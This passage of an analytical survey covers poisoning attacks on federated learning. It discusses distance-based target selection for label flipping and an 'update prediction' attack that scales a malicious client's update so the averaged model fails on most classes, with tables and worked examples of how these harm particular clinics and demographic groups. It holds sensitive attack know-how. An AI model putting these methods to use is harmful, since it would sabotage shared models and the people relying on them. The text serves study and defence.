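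Shejwalkar and colleagues may still be right that institutions rarely do this, since there are no documented cases in federated systems. A single dishonest client out of ten achieved nothing in the experiments with drawings or electrical signals. The institution best placed to succeed is one that holds most of the examples of a rare class, and the others are often least able to check that institution's labels.

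## Choosing the target class by its distance from the source class

In ordinary label flipping, the attacker fixes both classes in advance. In the semi-targeted attack that Sun and colleagues designed in 2022, the attacker fixes only the source class and looks for the target class that makes the attack easiest. *GShield* (2025), a paper on defences, lists semi-targeted poisoning as a third category beside targeted and untargeted poisoning.

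In principle, having a choice can't hurt the attacker. With ten classes there are nine possible targets, and the success rate for the best of them is by definition at least as high as for any other. Sun and colleagues infer that a semi-targeted attack is always more powerful than a targeted one. But this is only true if the attacker knows which target is best, and finding out for certain would mean trying the attack on every class. As a shortcut, they pick the class that is closest to the source class in the model's internal representation. (Other papers on poisoning use "distance" for the gap between a dishonest client's update and the honest ones, which some attacks keep small to avoid notice.)

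### Distance between class averages

This representation is the feature vector $h$, the list of numbers that the output layer receives. In Sun and colleagues' network, this vector had 200 entries. An attacker who has examples of every class can run them through the global model and average the feature vectors of each class:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} h(x)$$

Here $D_c$ is the attacker's set of examples of class $c$. The distance between two classes is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between their averages:

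$$d(c,c') = \lVert \mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k (\mu_{c,k}-\mu_{c',k})^2}$$

Suppose a mail filter reduces each message to just two numbers, and the attacker has two messages of each kind.

| Class | Feature vectors | Average | Distance from spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | (6, 1) and (8, 3) | (7, 2) | 0 |
| Newsletter | (3, 5) and (5, 7) | (4, 6) | √(3² + 4²) = 5 |
| Personal | (1, 13) and (3, 15) | (2, 14) | √(5² + 12²) = 13 |

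Newsletters are closer to spam than personal mail is, so the attacker would relabel spam as newsletters.

A simple classifier shows why the nearer class is an easier target. Suppose the filter assigns each message to the class with the nearest average. This is the same as using an output layer with weights $w_c = \mu_c$ and constants $b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. For a typical member of the source class, with features $h = \mu_S$, the score of the source class exceeds the score of the target class by

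$$z_S - z_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_S - \mu_T\rVert^2$$

The attacker has to close this gap to change the model's answer. The gap is 12.5 for newsletters and 84.5 for personal mail. As *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out, relabelling pushes the target class's output weights towards the features of the source class. Those features are the same for every target, so the weights must change nearly seven times as much to close the gap for personal mail as for newsletters.

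Sun and colleagues also expect an attack to survive training better if it needs only a small change. If ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, averaging removes nine tenths of what one dishonest client contributes, and the honest clients undo more of it in the following rounds.

In a real network, unlike this classifier, training changes the earlier layers too, which moves the feature vectors. The distance between class averages also doesn't measure how widely each class is spread, so two classes with distant averages can still overlap if their members vary a lot. An attack affects the overlapping members first.

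### Estimating distance from the source class alone

When data are unevenly distributed, a client may have few or no examples of the other classes and so can't calculate their averages. Sun and colleagues' second version needs only the client's source-class examples and the global model, which the server sends to every participant. For each other class, the attacker calculates how strongly the last layer would change if all these examples carried that class's label. It then picks the class with the smallest gradient.

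The gradient formula for label flipping shows what this measures. For a single example with features $h$ and predicted probabilities $p_j$, the size of the last layer's gradient under the label $c$ is

$$\lVert G_c\rVert = \lVert h\rVert\,\sqrt{1 - 2p_c + \sum_j p_j^2}$$

Only the term $p_c$ depends on the label, so the wrong class with the highest predicted probability gives the smallest gradient. Over many examples, the method picks the class with the highest average probability, giving more weight to examples with large and typical feature vectors.

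Suppose the filter gives a spam message probabilities of 97 percent for spam, 2 percent for newsletter and 1 percent for personal mail. The square root is 0.04 for spam, the true label, 1.379 for newsletter and 1.386 for personal mail. The values for the two wrong labels differ by only half a percent. The method would still rank them correctly, but the ranking depends on the very small probabilities that a well-trained model gives to wrong answers. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, each client had only about 50 source-class examples for estimating these probabilities.

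### Success rates

Sun and colleagues simulated 100 clients, each with 500 examples drawn at random. In each round, the server picked ten clients, and each made one pass through its data. The attack began only after the global model had stopped improving. They used three image datasets, and the source class was the third class in each: the handwritten digit 2 in MNIST, pullovers in Fashion-MNIST and birds in CIFAR-10.

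They call the share of dishonest clients the attacking frequency. At the lowest frequency, 0.01, there was one dishonest client, which took part in about one round in ten. They compared their attack with plain label flipping and with a scaled version that adjusts the size of the dishonest update to match honest ones. Their attack uses the same scaling, so comparing it with the scaled version isolates the effect of choosing the target class. The table shows the success rates.

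| Dishonest clients, data | Label flipping | Scaled label flipping | Nearest class | Smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100, MNIST | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.387 | 0.553 |
| 1 of 100, Fashion-MNIST | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.695 | 0.037 |
| 1 of 100, CIFAR-10 | 0.192 | 0.292 | 0.463 | 0.494 |
| 1 of 100, average | 0.140 | 0.185 | 0.515 | 0.361 |
| 5 of 100, average | 0.418 | 0.380 | 0.738 | 0.850 |
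| 10 of 100, average | 0.657 | 0.685 | 0.847 | 0.822 |

With one dishonest client, choosing the nearest class gave an average success rate of 0.515, against 0.185 for the scaled version. Sun and colleagues describe this as an increase of 1.8 times, which is the difference divided by 0.185. *Attacking-Distance-Aware Attack*, the later journal version by Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2024), instead gives the ratio of the two rates, which is 2.8. The advantage shrinks as the number of dishonest clients grows, and with ten of them the success rate was only 1.2 times as high as with the scaled version.

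The baseline figures are averages over different target classes, while the new attack uses only the class it selected. The comparison therefore shows that choosing the target class well works better than choosing it arbitrarily, but not that the method chooses better than common sense would, such as by guessing that cat is a good target class when the source class is dog.

The averages suggest how much the choice of target mattered on each data set. If the baselines covered all nine other classes, the success rates of scaled label flipping on MNIST must add up to 9 × 0.051, or 0.459. If the nearest class accounts for 0.387 of this, the other eight average less than 1 percent, so almost any other target would have failed. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 leaves an average of 27 percent for the other eight classes, so an attacker who chose badly could still have some success.

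Sun and colleagues report the highest success rate the attack reaches in 50 rounds, but the rate in a typical round is probably much lower. A single dishonest client takes part in only about five of those rounds, and Tolpegin and colleagues found that the source class can recover quickly once dishonest clients drop out.

The reported success rates also include ordinary mistakes. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, the unattacked model mistook 200 of 1,000 test dogs for cats, which would count as a 20 percent success rate even with no attacker. Perifanis and Pavlidis report this background rate for their circles and donuts, but Sun and colleagues' tables don't include it. The omission favours the new attack over the baselines, because a model usually makes more ordinary mistakes between similar classes.

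The results for the smallest-gradient version are hard to interpret because it did better than the nearest-class version at every frequency on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though it uses less information. If the two versions chose different targets, the nearest class was not the best one. If they chose the same target, the difference between 0.387 and 0.553 on MNIST is due to chance, and the other figures must be similarly uncertain.

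On Fashion-MNIST, the same version succeeded on only 3.7 percent of pullovers with one dishonest client, worse than either baseline. Sun and colleagues suggest that distances between classes are harder to estimate on this data set. But with five dishonest clients it succeeded on 90 percent, compared with 80 percent for the nearest-class version, so the method can find a good target there. The single dishonest client may also have been unlucky, since one client has about an 11 percent chance of taking part in at most two of 50 rounds. Still, the failure shows that an attacker who estimates the best target can do worse than one who picks a target at random.

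### Overall accuracy with the source class included

Sun and colleagues conclude that their attack leaves the legitimate task almost intact. With ten dishonest clients, they report a "main task accuracy" of 0.989 on MNIST and an attack success rate of 0.968. Their main task accuracy covers only the nine digits other than 2. A model that misreads nearly every 2 can't be 98.9 percent accurate on all ten digits.

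Adding the source class back gives the overall accuracy. If the source class is a fraction $p$ of the test set, $M$ is the accuracy on the other classes and $s$ is the success rate, the recall of the source class is at most $1-s$. So

$$\text{overall accuracy} \le (1-p)\,M + p\,(1-s)$$

For MNIST this is 0.9 × 0.989 + 0.1 × 0.032, or about 0.89. The table gives the result for all three data sets.

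| Data, 10 of 100 clients dishonest | Accuracy on the other nine classes | Success rate | Overall accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.810 | 0.902 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.702 | 0.654 | 0.67 |

An operator who tested the MNIST model on all ten digits would see accuracy fall by about 10 points. Perifanis and Pavlidis, who measured accuracy on all classes, found a drop of this size when all ten of their clients relabelled circles as donuts. The same model was still about 97.5 percent accurate on the nine other classes, so it would have looked almost undamaged on Sun and colleagues' measure.

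The true overall accuracy may be even lower, because the reported accuracy on the other classes is also the highest value in 50 rounds. This value is a poor measure of how much an attack harms those classes, because it can come from a different round than the highest success rate, perhaps one without any dishonest clients. Even when ten of the 100 clients are dishonest, about a third of rounds include none of them.

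With one dishonest client on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the other classes was 0.709 for the nearest-class version and 0.590 for plain label flipping. This is weak evidence that a well-chosen target protects the other classes, because a client that misses nine rounds in ten could hardly lower the best accuracy in 50 rounds by 12 points. The smallest-gradient version scored 0.590 with one dishonest client and 0.710 with five, which suggests that something other than the attack differed between the runs.

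Other studies support the narrower claim that the harm stays mostly within the source and target classes. Tolpegin and colleagues found this for classifiers. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* reports the same for image generators, where relabelling handwritten 3s as 2s had little effect on the other characters the model drew.

### Later tests and extensions

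The journal version extends the experiments to five data sets and three types of network, and tests several defences. The most effective was differential privacy, which in this setting limits the size of each update and adds random noise, but it didn't reduce the attack's success rate below 50 percent.

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the attack as a baseline for their own, using pictures from factories and power lines. The server used a different defence for each data set, and 8 of the 20 clients were dishonest. The table compares the attack with ordinary label flipping.

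| Data | Label flipping | Target chosen by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Power-line faults | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Steel surface defects | 25% | 55% |
| Material textures | 15% | 25% |

Choosing the target by distance helped on two of the three data sets, but only one success rate was above 50 percent, even with two fifths of the clients dishonest. The tests were also small. The power-line data set has only 20 to 33 test pictures per class, and a rate of 8.7 percent matches 2 pictures out of 23. Liu and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own attack was stronger. Still, their results suggest that the success rates in the original experiments don't carry over to every data set and defence.

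*Partner in Crime* (Sun, Sugrim and colleagues, 2024), from a different research group, uses similarity between classes for another purpose. Its attack keeps the target class fixed and also gives partly false labels to examples of other classes that resemble the source class. Across all pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, with 30 percent of clients dishonest, the median relative increase in success was 37 percent. For the median pair, success rose from 31.4 to 43.1 percent. When the extra examples were picked at random from the other classes, the effect was weaker, and in many cases the attack did worse than ordinary label flipping. The CIFAR-10 success rates are averages over the last ten rounds of three runs, which makes them more reliable than a maximum over 50 rounds.

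### Why similar classes are more exposed

If a nearby target class makes the attack easier, the classes with close neighbours are the most exposed. In the mail example, spam and newsletters are 5 units apart, while personal mail is about 8.2 units from newsletters and 13 from spam. Personal mail would therefore be harder for an attacker to get misclassified.

This would make the attack's effects unequal even when attackers are equally strong. Classes with close neighbours also tend to have lower recall before any attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model, for example, has much lower recall on cats, which are easy to confuse with other animals, than on automobiles. An attacker could therefore do the most damage to the classes the model already recognises worst.

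The unfairness matters most when people depend on the model to recognise the targeted class. A melanoma can look like a harmless mole, so it may be easier to make a shared skin cancer model fail melanoma patients than people with a more distinctive disease. Sun, Sugrim and colleagues included a similar pair in their tests, where the attack aimed to make a model of bowel tissue mistake tumour for mucosa, the normal lining of the bowel.

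The evidence that similar classes are more exposed is indirect. Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma's 2022 experiments used one source class per data set, so they compare targets for the same class but don't show whether a class with a close neighbour is harmed more than a class without one. Tolpegin and colleagues did compare source classes, but their results are mixed. For instance, airplanes often lost more recall than dogs, although the unattacked model confused airplanes with their target class far less often than it confused dogs with theirs.

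These results are weaker evidence against the idea than they first seem. Tolpegin and colleagues tested seven percentages of dishonest clients, and at the two highest the model recognised no dogs, so recall for dogs could not fall further. They also counted the model's existing mistakes instead of measuring distances between feature vectors, and a model may rarely confuse two classes that are close together. Similarity probably makes a class more vulnerable, but other differences between classes can matter as much.

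The choice of categories also affects this exposure. Suppose the designers of the mail filter add a class for shop promotions, whose average feature vector is (6, 3). Spam's nearest neighbour is now 1.4 units away instead of 5. The extra label might be useful to readers, but it would also give a spammer an easier target. A hospital that splits one diagnosis into several similar subtypes could create the same problem for its patients.

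## Pushing the global model towards a few favoured classes

Label flipping relabels training examples of one class as another. An attacker may instead want the global model to work on a few favoured classes and fail on the rest. Rance and Svoboda introduced such an attack in their 2023 preprint, and their 2025 paper added a theorem and more experiments.

The dishonest client first trains a copy of the global model on examples of the favoured classes only. In Rance and Svoboda's CIFAR-10 experiments, these were airplanes (class 0) and automobiles (class 1). Because the data contains only two labels, every training step lowers the scores of the other eight classes. Rance and Svoboda considered adding a procedure that makes the model unlearn the unwanted classes, but found it generally unnecessary.

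The harder part is getting this copy past the average, in which one client in ten counts for only a tenth.

### Making the average land on the attacker's model

Suppose the dishonest client holds a fraction $a$ of the training data used in a round. Write $v$ for the parameters it sends and $\bar w$ for the weighted average of what the honest clients send. FedAvg then gives

$$w_{t+1} = a\,v + (1-a)\,\bar w$$

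The attacker wants the result to equal its own model, $w^*$. Solving for $v$ gives $(w^* - (1-a)\bar w)/a$, but the attacker can't see $\bar w$. It has to put a guess $\hat w$ in its place:

$$v = \frac{w^* - (1-a)\,\hat w}{a} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w_{t+1} = w^* + (1-a)(\bar w - \hat w)$$

The new global model differs from the attacker's model by slightly less than the error in the guess. Dividing by $a$ makes the submitted parameters extreme but doesn't magnify this error.

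Model replacement, an older technique that Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed for backdoors, amounts to setting $\hat w = w_t$, which assumes that the honest clients will return the global model unchanged. This is nearly true once training has converged, because the honest clients then have little left to correct. A backdoor doesn't change this, since the model still handles ordinary inputs well. In *Evaluating attacks on fairness in Federated Learning*, a Cambridge undergraduate dissertation, Rance (2024) used model replacement to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. The backdoor worked on 98.89 percent of marked pictures, while overall accuracy fell only from 92.70 to 90.92 percent.

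An attack that ruins eight classes out of ten prevents convergence. The global model misclassifies most of the honest clients' pictures, so their updates strongly counteract the attack in every round. Rance and Svoboda therefore have the attacker predict these updates, in what they call the update prediction attack. The dishonest client trains a second copy of the global model in the ordinary way, on data like everyone else's, and uses the result as $\hat w$.

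Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data are updating a single parameter. Its value in the global model is 2.0, the attacker wants it to be 1.0, and the honest clients' values will average 2.5.

| What the dishonest client does | Its guess | What it sends | New global value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends its own model | none | 1.0 | 2.35 |
| Model replacement | 2.0 | −8.0 | 1.45 |
| Update prediction | 2.4 | −11.6 | 1.09 |

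Rance's experiments use model replacement to insert backdoors and update prediction to favour chosen classes. They don't test model replacement on the second task, so the advantage of update prediction there is supported by algebra rather than a measured comparison.

### How predictable honest clients are

The attack relies on one client guessing what the others will send without seeing their data. Rance and Svoboda support this assumption with a theorem that bounds the variance of the FedAvg average. The variance becomes small when many clients train for many passes, in large batches, on a lot of data. Someone who repeats the same training on similar data should therefore get a similar result. However, the bound falls only with the fourth root of the total number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

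The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also assumes that the noise from picking random batches averages out to zero, that the training steps shrink at a set rate, and that no client holds vastly more data than the average.

Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption. Rance concedes that small differences in the first few batches can lead two training runs towards different minima, even on similar data, but replies that the attacker starts each round from the same global model as everyone else, and that a network may behave much like a convex model over a short period of training. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

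The variance in the theorem comes from the random order of batches. The theorem takes each client's lowest point as given, although that point depends on the client's private data. The attacker's guess is therefore centred in the right place only if its own data lead to nearly the same lowest point as everyone else's. This should hold for large, evenly mixed data sets but may not for uneven data, and Rance and Svoboda acknowledge that the guess is then biased.

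In the experiments, the attacker also made a cruder guess than the theory calls for. Rance argues that an attacker could simulate the whole federation on its own data, but the attacker in the tests trained a single model on one client's worth of data. The attack still worked, and this is better evidence than the theorem that the attack is practical.

### Eight of ten classes lost

The preprint tested federations of 3, 10 and 30 clients, each with one dishonest member. All clients took part in every round and held equal amounts of evenly mixed CIFAR-10 images. The attack began either in the first round or after 80 clean rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

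| Clients | Attack | Two favoured classes | Other eight classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 92.45 | 90.67 | 91.03 |
| 3 | from round 80 | 93.35 | 0.34 | 18.94 |
| 3 | from the start | 89.65 | 0.06 | 17.89 |
| 10 | none | 94.35 | 90.19 | 91.02 |
| 10 | from round 80 | 91.60 | 0.73 | 18.90 |
| 10 | from the start | 78.25 | 0.03 | 15.67 |
| 30 | none | 91.30 | 85.67 | 86.87 |
| 30 | from round 80 | 87.05 | 0.11 | 17.50 |
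| 30 | from the start | 84.00 | 0.06 | 16.85 |

The overall figures agree with the accuracy formula. For ten clients and a late start, 0.2 × 91.60 + 0.8 × 0.73 is 18.90.

The favoured classes are usually favoured only relative to the others, since in five of the six attacked configurations they did worse than they would have done without the attack. Rance and Svoboda describe the attack as mainly a denial of service against the other classes. Where the favoured classes do gain, as with three clients and a late start, Rance's later analysis suggests that the model hasn't become better at recognising them. It has stopped predicting "bird", for example, so it no longer misclassifies ambiguous images of airplanes as birds.

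Rance and Svoboda think the attack did best with three clients because each then had more data, which made the prediction more reliable. But one malicious client in three exceeds the limit in their own threat model, which assumes that fewer than a tenth of the clients are malicious. Only the 30-client runs meet that condition, and they are the most informative because a single client with a thirtieth of the weight still wiped out eight classes.

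The 2025 paper repeated the ten-client test with the attacker present in every round. Overall accuracy fell from 92.70 to 17.90 percent. Rance's dissertation reports accuracy of 89.50 percent on the favoured classes and 0.00 percent on the rest. Rance points out that the server would probably not deploy such a model, even if it could not identify the client responsible.

### A small drop in the census data

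The same attack appears much milder on US census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.24 points, but the accuracy gap grew by 53.44 points. The 2025 paper describes the harmed records as those of women, but women make up 33.1 percent of the data according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). A fifty-point loss on a third of the records would have lowered overall accuracy by about 17 points, and gains on the other records could hardly have offset enough of that to leave a drop of only 3.24.

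In Rance's dissertation, the attacker trained its model on data that listed every woman as having a low income, regardless of her real income. The gap compares two groups of women and excludes men.

| | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Women earning up to $50,000 | 97.41% | 100.00% |
| Women earning more | 51.36% | 0.51% |
| Accuracy gap | 46.05 points | 99.49 points |

The harmed group, women with a high income, is small. *FairTest* (2015), a study of discrimination in data-driven software, found that 89 percent of the women in these data have a low income. The other 11 percent make up about 3.6 percent of all records. Rance doesn't give the size of the group, but the percentages fit 590 people, since 303 out of 590 is 51.36 percent and 3 out of 590 is 0.51 percent. The standard test set has 16,281 records, according to the *uci census codebook*, and 590 is also about 3.6 percent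 of that total.

Given these shares, the 50.85-point fall in accuracy for high-earning women lowered overall accuracy by 1.8 points. Low-earning women, about 29.5 percent of the records, gained 2.59 points, which raised overall accuracy by almost 0.8. The net loss from women was therefore about 1.1 points of the 3.24 that the paper reports. The rest must have come from men, whose accuracy would have had to fall by roughly 3 points. This is only an estimate, because Rance gives no figure for men and the reported results are medians of three trials. It suggests that the attack was less precise than intended, and that about two thirds of the overall drop came from men, not from the women it was meant to harm.

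The model also performed poorly for high-earning women before the attack, recognising barely half of them. The gap between the two groups of women was already 46 points, and the attack roughly doubled it.

### Other aggregation rules and uneven data

Many servers combine the average client update with updates from earlier rounds and adjust the step for each parameter, instead of simply adopting the average of the clients' models. The attacker's algebra assumes plain averaging, so it is no longer exact under such a rule. Rance and Svoboda ran the unmodified attack on the census task against three of these rules, FedAdaGrad, FedYogi and FedAdam. Each cell below gives the figure without the attack and then with it, from the detailed results in the dissertation.

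| Rule | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, high-earning women | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.81 → 81.57 | 51.36 → 0.51 | 46.05 → 99.49 |
| FedAdaGrad | 84.58 → 75.79 | 53.56 → 11.19 | 43.21 → 82.52 |
| FedYogi | 78.72 → 80.78 | 10.17 → 1.69 | 89.81 → 97.92 |
| FedAdam | 84.50 → 80.14 | 49.83 → 6.61 | 47.69 → 91.96 |

The attack remained strong under FedAdaGrad and FedAdam, though weaker than under FedAvg. For FedYogi, the 2025 paper reports a 51.87-point increase in the gap, but it measures that increase from the unattacked FedAvg model. Compared with an unattacked FedYogi model, the gap grew by only 8.11 points, because that model was already missing nine in ten high-earning women. Overall accuracy rose by 2 points under the attack. Rance and Svoboda kept the settings they had tuned for FedAvg, which probably explains why the unattacked FedYogi model performed poorly.

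The tests on uneven data used CIFAR-10 again, with the number of pictures per class and client drawn from a log-normal distribution. At the most uneven setting, a class one standard deviation above the median was about seven times as common as the median class. The attack weakened as the data became more uneven, but it still created a clear gap between the favoured classes and the rest. The paper shows this only as curves, without final percentages.

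The set-up helped the attacker because, according to Rance, the dishonest client always held a perfectly even mix of classes, however skewed the other clients' data was. A real participant in an uneven federation, such as a hospital that specialises in one disease, would have skewed data too, and so a worse basis for predicting the other clients. The test shows that the attack can work when honest clients' data is uneven, but not that a typical client in such a federation could carry it out.

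### What the attacker must know, and when it must take part

The attacker needs the current global model, which the server sends to every participant, and full control over the parameters its own client returns. It also needs some data similar to the other participants' data. It never sees the honest participants' updates.

The attacker also needs to estimate how much data the other clients contribute, because that determines $a$. A rough estimate is enough. If the attacker assumes half the true total but predicts everything else perfectly, the average still moves halfway from the honest result to the attacker's model.

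These requirements look modest, but the attack took some effort to get working. Rance first let the attacker see the honest updates, then gradually removed this access until the attack worked without it. With high learning rates, the attacker's predictions of these updates could be so inaccurate that training diverged. The experiment on language data was especially sensitive to small changes. Rance and Svoboda also searched many settings for the best ones, which an attacker inside a live federation couldn't easily do.

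In all the 2025 paper's experiments, the dishonest client took part in every round. Rance considers this unnecessary and says that attacking in a single round has practically a very similar effect. The equation supports this for the next global model, which one well-aimed submission can replace outright. But the honest clients keep training, and Rance found that after an attack stopped, the damaged classes recovered faster than a new model learns them. An attacker therefore has to keep taking part or be present near the end of training.

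Assuming that the dishonest client takes part in every round makes no difference in small federations where every client does. It matters much more among large numbers of phones. The language experiment simulated 10,000 clients, of which the server used 100 per round for 100 rounds, and the simulation always included the dishonest client. With random selection, a single dishonest client would have had about a 63 percent chance of taking part at least once and a 1 percent chance of being in the last round.

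### From favoured classes to one answer for everything

The attacked CIFAR-10 models still told airplanes from automobiles about as well as before, so they were not predicting a single class. But if they also assigned nearly all the other pictures to those two classes, as their training would suggest, then one of the two received at least about half of all predictions, and it would not take much more for the models to assign every input to the same class.

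A single favoured class would probably be enough. When every training label is the same, the model can reduce its loss without using the image, by raising that class's score for every input, whereas a model trained on two classes must still use the image to separate them.

The constants in the output layer show how this happens. The score of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where only the first part depends on the input. Class $A$ therefore beats class $c$ whenever

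$$(w_A - w_c)\cdot h + (b_A - b_c) > 0$$

The final layer scores each class by adding a constant, the bias, to a weighted sum of the features. If the weighted sum never favours another class over $A$ by more than 6, then giving $A$ a lead of more than 6 in the biases makes the model answer $A$ for every input. Training only on examples labelled $A$ widens this lead at every step. The earlier layers might still separate all ten classes, but the biases override that separation. Large changes to the weights can have the same effect.

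Very unequal class sizes can also push the global model towards a few favoured classes. If there are two favoured classes and nearly all the examples belong to one of them, a model gains little from learning to tell the two apart.

The census attack produced this outcome for women. The model predicted a low income for all of the roughly 5,400 women in the test set except about three, who were high earners. It was still about 89 percent accurate for women, because 89 percent of those in the test set do have low incomes. The attacker's false labels and the imbalance in the data both pushed the model towards predicting low incomes.

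The clearest case across a whole test set is probably an experiment by Rance and Svoboda, although they don't describe it this way. They trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit comments. The paper says that the attack lowers accuracy after the word "I", and Rance explains that the attacker's data always had a full stop there. Overall accuracy fell from 18.08 to 4.52 percent. Accuracy rose from 0 to 100 percent on the data the attack favoured and fell from 18.94 to 0 percent on everything else.

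These numbers suggest a model that predicts a full stop whatever the text, not one that fails after only one word. The overall figures imply that the favoured data made up about 4.5 percent of the test set and that the attack destroyed accuracy on the rest. A small language model could predict real comments perfectly only if the correct answer were the same each time. Always predicting a full stop would produce exactly this pattern if about one answer in 22 is a full stop. When Rance repeated the attack on a server that limits the size of updates and adds noise, overall accuracy was again 4.52 percent. Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree so closely unless both always give the same answer. This remains an inference from the accuracies, since neither work reports which words the model predicted.

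The server's own measures can also lead the model to predict only one class. On the census task, with the same limits and noise but no attacker, the model was 75.66 percent accurate and recognised about 3 of the 590 high-earning women. Rance notes that a model which always predicts the majority class would score about the same. With the attack, accuracy was 76.38 percent and the model predicted low income for every woman. Because 76.07 percent of all records in the data are at or below $50,000, the model must have predicted low income for nearly all the men too.

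Rance and Svoboda didn't test the attack with only one favoured class on CIFAR-10. Their results make it likely that the attack would then cause the model to predict only one class, but for balanced image classes this is still an inference. Counting how often the model predicts each class would be an easy way to check.

### Similar drift without an attacker

An honest client whose photos show only airplanes and automobiles trains almost the same model as the attacker. Its labels are correct, but training on them still raises the model's scores for those two classes and lowers its scores for the other eight. If a client has photos of only one class, training pushes its local model towards predicting that class for every image.

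Averaging the clients' updates usually keeps the global model from favouring a few classes. Suppose ten clients each hold one of ten classes, and the model starts out giving every class a probability of 10 percent. In one training step, each client raises the constant for its own class by 0.9 units and lowers the other nine by 0.1. These changes cancel when averaged over all ten clients. If the client with airplanes misses the round, the constant for airplanes falls by 0.1, while each of the others rises by a ninth as much, about 0.011.

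Absences of this kind are common when the server picks few clients. If a fifth of a large pool of clients have each class and the server picks five clients per round, about a third of rounds include no client with a given class. The model's accuracy on that class then falls until the server picks a client that has it, much as it does when dishonest clients take part in only some rounds of a label-flipping attack.

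Drift can occur even when every client takes part. Rance explains that the global model may become unfair even if the clients' combined data has exactly the right mix, because each client trains on many batches before the server averages the results. After the first step the clients' models differ, and each client's later steps correct errors that the global model doesn't have, so the clients' pushes may no longer cancel out.

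How bad this gets depends on the federation. Rance and Svoboda constructed a toy example in which five clients held only some of the possible inputs to a logical function and a sixth held an input that no other client had. With plain averaging and all six clients in every round, the global model was right on every input. In their CIFAR-10 tests with uneven data, accuracy without an attack was also about equal on the two favoured classes and the rest. But the unattacked FedYogi model missed nine in ten high-earning women even though every client had the same mix of data, so large gaps between groups can arise without an attacker or uneven data.

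Honest drift is weaker than the attack because an honest client's model counts in proportion to its data, while the attacker scales its submission to outweigh everyone else's. Honest drift also changes direction as different clients take part, so the classes it harms tend to change from round to round, whereas an attack always damages the same ones. The server can therefore roughly tell the two apart by tracking each class's recall over many rounds, but this fails for a class that only one client holds. If the server seldom picks the one hospital that treats a rare disease, nearly every round pushes the model away from predicting that disease, and its recall may stay low throughout training even without an attack.

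## When a failing class becomes harm to a group or a client

When a shared model stops recognising a class, each client loses accuracy in proportion to how common the class is in its own data, so some clients suffer far more than others. The failure also harms a social group if the class is more common among people of one sex or race, or if the model's new errors fall mostly on that group.

### Two clinics and one failing diagnosis

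The formula for overall accuracy also works for a single client. Write $\pi_{jk}$ for the share of client $j$'s examples that belong to class $k$, and $r_k$ for the global model's recall on that class. The client's accuracy is then

$$a_j = \sum_k \pi_{jk}\, r_k$$

*AntiFLipper* uses this formula to explain why honest clients can report low accuracy. They may have more examples of the classes on which the model is less accurate.

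Suppose a general skin clinic and a cancer clinic share a model that recognises 90 percent of cases of each of three conditions, including melanoma. An attack lowers its recall for melanoma to 10 percent and changes nothing else.

| | General clinic | Cancer clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,700 | 300 |
| Share with melanoma | 2% | 60% |
| Share with harmless moles | 58% | 35% |
| Share with eczema | 40% | 5% |
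| Accuracy before the attack | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 88.4% | 42% |

The cancer clinic's accuracy falls to 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.42. Each clinic's accuracy drops by its melanoma share times the 80-point fall in recall, which is 48 points for the cancer clinic and 1.6 for the general one. Accuracy over all 10,000 patients falls only from 90 to 87 percent because the cancer clinic is small.

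The general clinic might not notice any loss of accuracy. If the attack relabels melanomas as harmless moles, the model may recognise real moles slightly better. Target classes gained up to 3 points of recall in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, and a 3-point gain on moles would add 1.7 points to the general clinic's accuracy, cancelling its loss. But the model would still miss nine in ten melanoma patients at both clinics, and the general clinic has more of them than the cancer clinic, 194 against 180.

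The formula assumes that recall for a class is the same at every client. This assumption can fail if, for example, the clinics use different cameras or their patients have different skin tones. Each clinic then needs its own recall figures, and the cancer clinic could lose more or less than its melanoma share suggests.

The formula shows that when every client has the same mix of classes, an attacker can make the model unfair between classes without making it unfair between clients. Rance and Svoboda say in their 2023 preprint that an attacker with a minority of the clients can't cause the first kind of unfairness without the second. But in their own CIFAR-10 tests, the honest clients had evenly mixed data, so the model that had lost eight of its ten classes should have been about equally inaccurate for each of them. The variance of accuracy across clients, a common measure of fairness in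 federated learning, would have been close to zero.

### From a class to a group of people

When a class fails, accuracy for a group, like accuracy for a client, falls in proportion to how common that class is in it. Suppose a disease affects 5 percent of one ethnic group and 0.1 percent of another, and a model detects 90 percent of cases in both. If an attack makes the model miss every case, its accuracy falls by 4.5 points for the first group and 0.09 points for the second. The attacker has not used anyone's ethnicity, but a member of the first group is 50 times as likely to have the disease and be missed by the model.

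An attack can also affect one group more than another within the same class, and the gap can be larger when the attack partly succeeds than when it completely succeeds. Label flipping first affects the cases the model was least sure about. If the attacker relabels a fifth of the class, these are the cases below 62.5 percent confidence. Suppose 30 percent of women with a disease fall below this level, but only 10 percent of men with it. Recall then drops from 100 percent to 70 percent for women and 90 percent for men. If the attacker relabels more than half the cases, recall drops to zero for both groups and the 20-point gap disappears.

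Researchers usually measure such gaps for models that make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Write $\hat Y = 1$ for a positive prediction, $Y$ for the true class, and $A$ for a sensitive trait with two values. Demographic parity requires the model to give positive predictions equally often in both groups. The parity gap is the distance from this ideal:

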